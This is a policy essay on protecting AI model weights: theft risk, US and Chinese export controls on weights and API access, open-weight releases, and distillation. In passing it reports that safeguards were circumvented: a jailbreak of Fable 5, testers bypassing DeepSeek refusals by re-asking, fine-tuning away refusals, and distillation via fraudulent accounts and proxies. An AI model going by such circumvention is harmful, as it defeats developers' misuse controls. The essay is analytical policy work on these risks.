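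Such information is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study, explains that the information is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. A laboratory could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of what a rival would need to train a similar model.

The small number of reported thefts of weights is a poor guide to how many have happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

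A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone had stolen a particular model. Suppose also that the developer would notice 30% of such thefts, and that half of those it noticed would become public. A theft would then have a 15% chance of becoming known and an 85% chance of staying hidden. If nobody has reported one, the chance that it happened anyway is:

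(0.2 × 0.85) ÷ (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) ≈ 17.5%

The lack of a reported theft has lowered the estimate only from 20% to 17.5%. If developers noticed and disclosed 90% of thefts, the estimate would fall to about 2.4%.

Nobody knows what share of weight thefts are detected, but laboratories have gone a long time without noticing other failures. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in the safety filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The gap affected about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Security teams watch for intruders more actively than for missing filters, but a theft would also leave the service working normally, so nothing obvious would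 prompt anyone to check.

There is somewhat better evidence that Chinese companies are not openly selling stolen American models. Outsiders could expose such a theft by comparing the model's answers with the original's, and the best Chinese models still trail the American ones in independent tests. Neither comparison would reveal an intelligence service that used stolen weights only for its own hacking.

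In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

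Full answers would be useful because failed attempts show who is trying and how often, which the public record of successful thefts doesn't. But companies could report only the attempts they had noticed, so one with poor monitoring might truthfully report fewer than a careful one.

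## Can export law hold weights and access to models?

While security measures stop people from taking weights without permission, export law restricts what a developer chooses to do with them, such as copying them to a data centre abroad, licensing them to a foreign company or selling foreigners access to the model. The United States adopted an export control on weights in 2025 and restricted access to two models in 2026, but has since abandoned both measures. China published a draft control of its own in October 2026.

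### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, cover software and technology as well as goods. Sending a controlled file from California to London is an export, even though the original stays in California. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". Under this rule, an engineer who shows restricted blueprints to a French colleague in Boston has exported them to France. Published information is mostly outside the regulations.

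Remote use of a model doesn't fit these definitions well. If a customer in London sends a question to a model in Virginia, chips in Virginia do the calculation and send back a few paragraphs of text. The customer never receives the weights and can't run the model once the developer closes the account. BIS published advisory opinions on this kind of arrangement in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in a Mondaq article (2026) that BIS did not consider using software over the internet an export if the user received no technology or source code.

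That position made sense for accounting programs, but someone who wants a model to find flaws in a bank's software can get most of the benefit without having a copy of the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

A model's answer can occasionally be an export itself. If a model wrote out the restricted design of a missile part for a foreign customer, the text would probably count as controlled technology, regardless of what produced it. To enforce that rule, a developer would have to judge every answer, and many harmful answers wouldn't match anything on the control lists.

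It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model counts as "technology". The 2018 statute behind the regulations defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. A drawing of a turbine blade is necessary for making the blade, but a general-purpose model is hard to call necessary for any one item, even though it is useful for nearly everything. The definition in the regulations does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so its drafters can't have meant general-purpose AI models.

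### Classification 4E091

BIS added model weights to the American export control list in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under classification number 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and a company would have needed a licence to send them to much of the world. It controlled only the weights themselves, so a developer could still sell foreigners access to a model that stayed in the United States.

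BIS exempted published weights because nobody can practically contain them. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since there is little point in withholding a model when a better one is free. This second exemption widened whenever someone published a more powerful model. Suppose the best published model scores 100 on some scale of ability, and three closed models above the compute threshold score 90, 110 and 130. The rule would cover the models scoring 110 and 130. If someone then published a model that scored 120, the rule would cover only the one scoring 130. A publisher in another country could therefore remove the controls on an American company's closed model.

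A developer could also have avoided the rule by publishing its model, which would have made the weights available to anyone. Few companies would give away a product worth billions to avoid a licence application, but with this exemption the rule worked only as long as developers had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

Complying with the AI Diffusion Rule would have been fairly easy. Only a few companies train such models, and they know where the official copies are and could have obeyed mostly by not sending copies to certain data centres. There is no record of how well the rule would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

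That announcement didn't legally end 4E091, although some later accounts, including one by ChinaTalk (2026), treat it as the end. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted a year later that BIS still hadn't removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review, apparently meant as a replacement, but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS formally removed the old rule through its November rule on chips and remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the November rule on the 16th, and it took effect on publication three days later.

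For about eighteen months, then, a company that sent such weights abroad without a licence was relying on a press release. BIS has not replaced 4E091 with a new classification for weights. Broader rules, such as those on embargoed countries and weapons programmes, may still cover some transfers.

### The letter to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went much further than 4E091, which was still in the regulations but not enforced. In a signed letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

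Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because it informs one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters privately to chip companies about particular customers in China, and that public rules often follow. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

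The department acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to officials, according to Reddie. Officials were reportedly worried that the method gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic disputed this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But by its account the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had no official version to compare with Anthropic's.

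Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 statute that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security thought the letter probably rested on a power over weapons of mass destruction but hadn't seen its text, so Mayer Brown's account is the better one to follow.

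The military-intelligence ground could plausibly justify keeping a strong hacking model away from Chinese spies. It is much harder to apply to a Canadian accountant, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it worldwide. Both grounds also depend on treating the model as a controlled item and access through an API as a release of it. Treating API access as a release contradicts the three advisory opinions, which BIS had never withdrawn. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS didn't yet have authority to control remote access.

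Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. It said only that it had to do this "to ensure compliance." Mayer Brown reports that the company did so because it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice. That is easy to believe, because an internet address gives a user's approximate location but can't distinguish a French citizen in Boston from an American one. Many people also use the models through products that other companies have built on the API, and Anthropic may know nothing about these users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI companies would have to consider checking their users' nationality. Anthropic described its user base as hundreds of millions of people, and checking 300 million users at a million a day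 would take 300 days.

Reddie says a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made American customers feel the effects of an order directed at foreigners.

Lutnick partly lifted the order in a second letter on 26 June. The two letters are dated two weeks apart, which matches Reddie's account, though Mayer Brown says one week. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of named trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted.

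Fable 5 reportedly returned on 1 July, and a 6 July trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities lists the Commerce Department's withdrawal of the order among recent policy changes. The episode therefore lasted less than four weeks. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had already sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. If the withdrawal ends that case, the courts will have left the main legal question open, much as they did with encryption.

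The order's effects abroad went beyond the legal dispute. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected it to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. A company in Sydney that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a suspected jailbreak in which it had no part, and the June exemption did not help it. Such a company now has a reason to prefer a model it can download, even if that model is weaker.

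The order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. It also showed that nationality is a poor basis for deciding who gets access. A rule that restricted certain functions to verified organisations would be easier to follow, because a company would have to check a few thousand organisations instead of every user's passport.

Other developers also had no way to know what would bring them a similar letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary classification, so that all developers face the same threshold. The November rule on remote access avoids part of the legal problem by making a chip's licence depend on who will use the chip, so BIS doesn't have to call the use itself an export. The rule applies only to models that run on controlled chips outside the United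 States, so it wouldn't have covered Fable 5 running in Virginia.

### China's Announcement 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after Washington threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought the app's US business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In Announcement 48, on 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them concerning AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that they could export only with a licence.

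The most important entry covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A company would need a licence to send any of these abroad if the model meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
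- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export

By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test, ChinaTalk reports, but four had met the second, including Kimi K3. The difference comes mostly from a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training compute is roughly:

6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

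One of the four models is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By the usual naming convention, it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible figure but only an assumption, the total would be:

6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the compute threshold, although the model is well above the parameter threshold. A rule like 4E091, which counted only operations, would not have covered it. However, parameter counts are easier to manipulate, since a company can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay below the threshold. Companies may not be tempted to do this for long, because Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

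The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. ChinaTalk explains that the draft names no ranking body and that the test could draw on public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety or training efficiency. Rankings often disagree, so a fairly weak model could qualify because it is popular. A model could also enter or leave the top ten while its developer was negotiating a sale. But unlike a fixed number, the test won't become outdated as models improve.

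On the question that troubled the Americans, the Chinese ministry gave a direct answer. In its published answers to reporters, it said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Jincheng Tongda & Neal apply this to one restricted model that a company takes abroad in four ways:

- If the company runs the model in China and foreigners use it through an API or website, there is no export of the model.
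- If it gives a foreign customer the weights, there is an export, even if it keeps the intellectual property.
- If it copies the weights to its own data centre abroad, there is still an export, but it may get an automatic licence.
- If it puts a lightweight version on phones or laptops, the restriction on large models doesn't apply.

The last case leaves a gap, because the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" and a heavily compressed copy may keep much of the original's ability. The law firm advises companies not to assume that calling a model lightweight will exempt it.

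The exclusion for hosted services gives companies a reason to keep their weights in China, but they are short of chips there. If they serve foreign customers from rented data centres in Southeast Asia, they have to move the weights out of China and may need a Chinese licence. The chip supplier now also needs an American licence above a certain amount of computing power.

#### Data and agents

Other entries depend on a model's training data. A company couldn't export a model that it offers as a service if the model was trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category. If the model was trained on "important data", the next category, the company would need a licence, unless that data was legally public or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and met other conditions. If officials measured the share in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would be 30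 billion. These entries apply even if the data never leaves China, on the theory that the weights carry some of the data's value.

The Chinese controls have separate entries for agents, which neither American measure had. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists task planning, tool use, cooperation between agents and strategic decision-making as technologies that would need a licence above certain performance levels. China would ban exports of high-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, and of AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection.

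The draft therefore covers more than an agent's weights, since a planning system can need a licence even if the model inside it doesn't. But it controls only who receives the technology, not where a running agent goes or what it reaches. The ministry's exclusion for API services refers specifically to large models, so it is unclear how officials would treat a Chinese company that rents out a powerful agent from servers in Beijing.

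#### Open release and registration

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open releases of restricted technology, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says these would let exports proceed upon registration. Akin cautions that the government hasn't released all the details. ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives developers some reason to publish large models before it becomes law.

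One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign company take control of it. The rule also covers exports already under way on that date, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Registration is neither a licence nor government approval of the export. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to restrict. On the registration form, Beijing asks about exports made without a contract, perhaps to learn about open releases.

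The requirement to register changes of control seems to be a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, a similar deal could need an export licence.

The rest was still a draft in early December, after comments closed on 15 November. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the final scope as undecided, and on 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) treated the announcement as a proposal.

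Companies may already be adjusting to the draft. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' hacking abilities. The timing fits, but other causes are likely. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had also carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. And Alibaba, unlike most publishers of free models, has a large cloud business that earns money when customers use a model through its servers.

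*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for Indian businesses that run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. These businesses can keep the versions they have but can't be sure of getting the next ones.

### What each measure can reach

| | 4E091 | Letter to Anthropic | Announcement 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Sending certain closed weights abroad | Any foreign person's access to two named models | Sending weights and other core technology out of China |
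| Use through an API | Allowed | Needs a licence | Allowed for large models |
| Who can comply | The few companies that hold such weights | A company able to shut the model off for everyone | Companies that can establish their model's size, training compute and ranking |
| What publication does | Frees that model and any weaker closed one | Leaves nobody able to withdraw the model | Ends the controls on whatever became public |
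| Status in early December 2026 | Removed on 19 November | Withdrawn by 6 July | Draft, with registration in force |

4E091 and the Chinese draft both control the weights file, which is easier to define than access. Officials can tell when a file has left the country, and a developer can decide not to send it. But a foreign customer who only wants the model's help can get it through an API. That may be acceptable if the worry is a rival state building on the technology, because the rival can't take the model apart or keep it after a dispute. For hacking or biological weapons, the answers a customer gets matter more than the file, and a control on transfers has to rely on the developer to refuse dangerous requests.

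The letter to Anthropic addressed that second worry, and for a closed model it worked within hours. But the department used a power of doubtful scope, gave no public reasons and set a restriction that the company couldn't obey without also cutting off its American customers. A clear statute could fix most of this. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts.

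No such statute could do the same for published weights. If a company had published a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the same letter would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded. All three measures therefore depend on a developer's earlier decision about whether to publish.

Only the Chinese draft gives a government any part in that decision. It requires a licence for a new open release, which is the officials' last chance to refuse, but the ministry has promised to grant such licences more or less automatically. In practice, the ministry would know about a release but have little control over it. Officials could become stricter later, perhaps for models with strong hacking abilities, but they would have to act before the upload, because the draft doesn't cover models that are already public.

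## How do published weights and distillation spread capabilities?

A capability can spread even if nobody smuggles a chip or steals a file. A developer can publish the weights of a model that does roughly what a closed model does. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. If the rival then publishes its model's weights, anyone can download abilities that the original developer meant to sell one answer at a time.

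### Why a release is permanent

Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, which takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. If someone learns to evade the safeguards, the developer can release a corrected version but can't update every existing copy, and people who prefer the old version will keep it.

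Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so some safeguards are in the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it refuses less often. According to AISI, this is often easy. It takes far less compute than the original training, and the model can keep most of its other abilities.

When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, UK AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations either. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models, but that people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway. Tests of an open model therefore mostly measure how well its safeguards stop people who make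 little effort to get around them.

Licences for published weights do little to prevent misuse. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, which TechInformed describes as allowing anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. The licence's conditions protect Moonshot's income. Large businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry Moonshot's branding.

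### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the release of a closed model and that of an open one with similar ability is the time governments have to prepare. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this gap averaged four months, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and measured the time between the two dates.

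"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model that is probably worse can pass. Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the test scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its figures may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

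AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that simulation as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI relies less on the simulations because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

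| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, in short tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking, on a combined index | 6 to 7 months |

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four (2026). The methods differ too much to infer a trend by comparing rows of the table. In every estimate, though, the gap is a matter of months. So is the lag between Chinese and American models, which overlaps with the open-model gap because the leading open models are Chinese.

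An average can also hide a sudden jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match these models. In July, Kimi K3 was still well short of the best American models.

However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, seven attempts would give it a better than even chance of at least one success:

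1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the success rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But an attacker who runs the model privately can keep trying against one weakly protected company after another, with no developer to notice the pattern and close the account.

### The hardware an open model needs

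Unlike the smallest LLaMA, the largest open models don't run on a laptop. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's catalogue, so it takes up roughly 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and the standard setup in its makers' guide, *GLM 5.2*, splits the model across the eight chips of a single server. Eight H200s together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model.

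Kimi K3's file is about twice as large as GLM-5.2's. vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for at least eight GB300s, which are among the most powerful AI chips on sale, or eight comparable AMD chips. It calls for several servers if the model has to handle real traffic. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a commercial service. It would take roughly 223 B300s, a closely related chip, to reach the American threshold for remote access, which is more than three times 64.

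Most users of open models will pay a hosting company to run them. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hosting company can monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed model does, but a customer it turns away can use the same weights through another host or run them on its own server if it has one.

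### The case for openness

Publishing weights also does a lot of good. Researchers who study the inner workings of models need the weights, and AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its work. A developer that keeps its weights private could give a few researchers access, but it would choose which researchers and which questions they could investigate.

AISI notes that an open model gives businesses a base that no supplier can alter or retire. The Fable 5 shutdown suggests that this advantage is more than theoretical.

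Open models also put pressure on prices, because a closed developer has less power to overcharge customers who can switch to a free model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They think this is new, and that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025.

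The argument that open weights help defenders is more contested. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Each is probably right about some defenders. A technology company with good engineers can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to install a software update.

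Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most dangerous abilities. A business that wants a dependable model for reading contracts loses little if the model is poor at breaking into networks. The critic argues only that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which would still allow most open models. However, hacking and ordinary programming draw on much the same skills, so a developer may not be able to remove one without harming the other. Defenders who need a strong hacking model to test their own systems would also have to get it from a closed supplier.

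Governments have done little to separate dangerous releases from the rest. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk before release, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open models. Under China's draft, open models would get licences almost automatically.

### How distillation works

Companies commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A weaker model, called the student, learns from the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The developer writes questions that test the skill it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for example by running each program the teacher wrote and keeping those that work. Finally, it trains the student to produce the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights in small steps, as in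 pre-training.

Owning the teacher makes this more efficient. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "red", 30% "blue" and 10% "green". Its owner can read off all three probabilities and adjust the student to minimise

−(0.6 × log q₁ + 0.3 × log q₂ + 0.1 × log q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the student's probabilities for the same words. The sum is smallest when the two models agree exactly. A customer who uses the teacher through an API usually sees only the word it picked. Training on picked words leads to the same result on average, but it takes many more answers. An outsider who wants to distil a closed model therefore needs a huge number of exchanges with it.

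Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the teacher model's answers, such as how it lays out a solution, breaks up a problem or recovers from a mistake in using a tool. It works much better when the teacher writes out its reasoning. Facts that never come up in the questions don't transfer, and a student model that is too small for a skill will tend to copy the look of the teacher's answers and fail on unfamiliar problems.

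A student model can't learn from answers the teacher refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. The public versions of the best American models have safeguards that limit their help with hacking, so somebody collecting their answers would often get refusals. This is a hypothesis, and Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking skills. Conversely, a student trained only on useful answers gets no examples of refusals, so it may acquire the teacher's skills without learning when to refuse.

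### Why the student still needs chips

Suppose a company collects 28.8 million exchanges and each contains 1,000 tokens, or 28.8 billion tokens in all. That is about 0.1% of the 30 trillion tokens assumed earlier for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model, which appears to use 95 billion parameters for each token. Training a model of that kind on the exchanges would take:

6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (2.88 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

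The 757 H100s that fit under the American threshold could do this in about 15 hours at 40% utilisation, or about six days if each exchange were ten times as long, as may be common in agentic coding. But the same chips would need nearly two years to pre-train the model so that it could learn from those answers.

Distillation replaces the expensive search for a good way to solve problems and some of the data, but very little of the pre-training. A company with no capable model of its own can't get one just by paying to ask another model a few million questions, unless it starts from someone else's open model. The company also needs chips to serve the distilled model to customers.

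### The allegations of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about agentic coding and tool use, and said it caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also said Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

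Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

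Such campaigns are hard to stop partly because each account looks ordinary. Over 45 days, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic would have to notice that thousands of these accounts were working together, perhaps from their payment details or how similar their questions were. Stricter limits on each account would hurt real customers, and the operators would only have to open more accounts.

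In April, a White House memo quoted by PC Gamer accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quotes them calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate but object to misusing accounts, hiding the origin of requests behind proxy servers,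 and evading developers' controls in other ways.

China's embassy in Washington had already rejected similar claims, calling the one in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Both statements came before the September advisory, so neither responds to its details.

Large-scale collection probably took place, given how specific Anthropic's figures are and that three agencies endorsed the broader charge. But there seems to be no independent estimate of how much distillation contributed to any of these models. Making one would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, or at least seeing what went into it. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how it collected Kimi K3's training data or how much text it used, according to NVIDIA (2026).

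Token counts don't show how much distillation contributed to a model's abilities. Collected answers might be 0.1% of a model's training data and still account for much of its skill at coding, because they show complete solutions to hard problems. They might equally have saved the company a few weeks of work it could have done itself. A lag of some months behind the leader doesn't show that a company relied on distillation either, since one that learned from public research and worked hard would also trail by some months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies serve a government that wants to slow those companies down, so the claim that distillation is the core of China's strategy needs better evidence than either has published.

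### Months, unless other developers hold back

A developer with perfect security can still lose its lead on a given capability within a few months. If the recent pattern holds, an open model will match today's best closed model in four to seven months, or somewhat later after a big jump in capability. Distillation may shorten that time, and a rival can begin distilling the closed model the day it goes on sale. The developer could delay this by keeping the model to itself or selling it only to customers it has checked, but it would then earn less.

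It can do nothing about a rival that reaches the same ability independently and publishes. Suppose five other developers will each be able to match a dangerous model within a year, and each has an 80% chance of deciding to keep its own version closed. The chance that all five do is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Each of the five developers is fairly cautious, yet the chance that at least one publishes its weights is two in three. If rules or a shared test for dangerous abilities raised each developer's chance of holding back to 98%, the chance that nobody publishes would be about 90%. The five have to include developers in both China and the United States, because a single release in either country would make the weights available to everyone.

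Without such restraint, guarding the weights delays the spread of a capability by months. Four months is long enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model can find, if defenders get access to the model first, but too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a pathogen that the model could help someone make.

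## Are controls on chips or on weights more effective?

Neither chip controls nor weight controls are better for every purpose. A government that wants to slow a rival state's next model has to obstruct a project that uses tens of thousands of chips. Keeping a finished model from terrorists requires stopping every copy, and one copy runs on a few servers. An agent that spreads by itself needs both a copy of its weights and chips to run on.

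*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that falling costs bring any given AI ability within reach of more people, but that the best models will come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. This is one reason chip controls work better for a government that cares who leads in AI than for one that wants to keep a particular ability from everyone else.

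### Slowing a rival state

Chip controls can slow a rival even if some chips are smuggled, because the rival needs chips in bulk. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026) calculated that selling China 1 million H200s would increase the AI compute it installed domestically that year by 250%. That implies China would otherwise have installed the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s. Smugglers would have to operate on an enormous scale to match such a sale.

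Officials can also use black-market prices and trade figures to tell, at least roughly, whether a chip control is failing. They can't easily recover smuggled chips, but they can restrict the next generation, and the smuggled ones become outdated.

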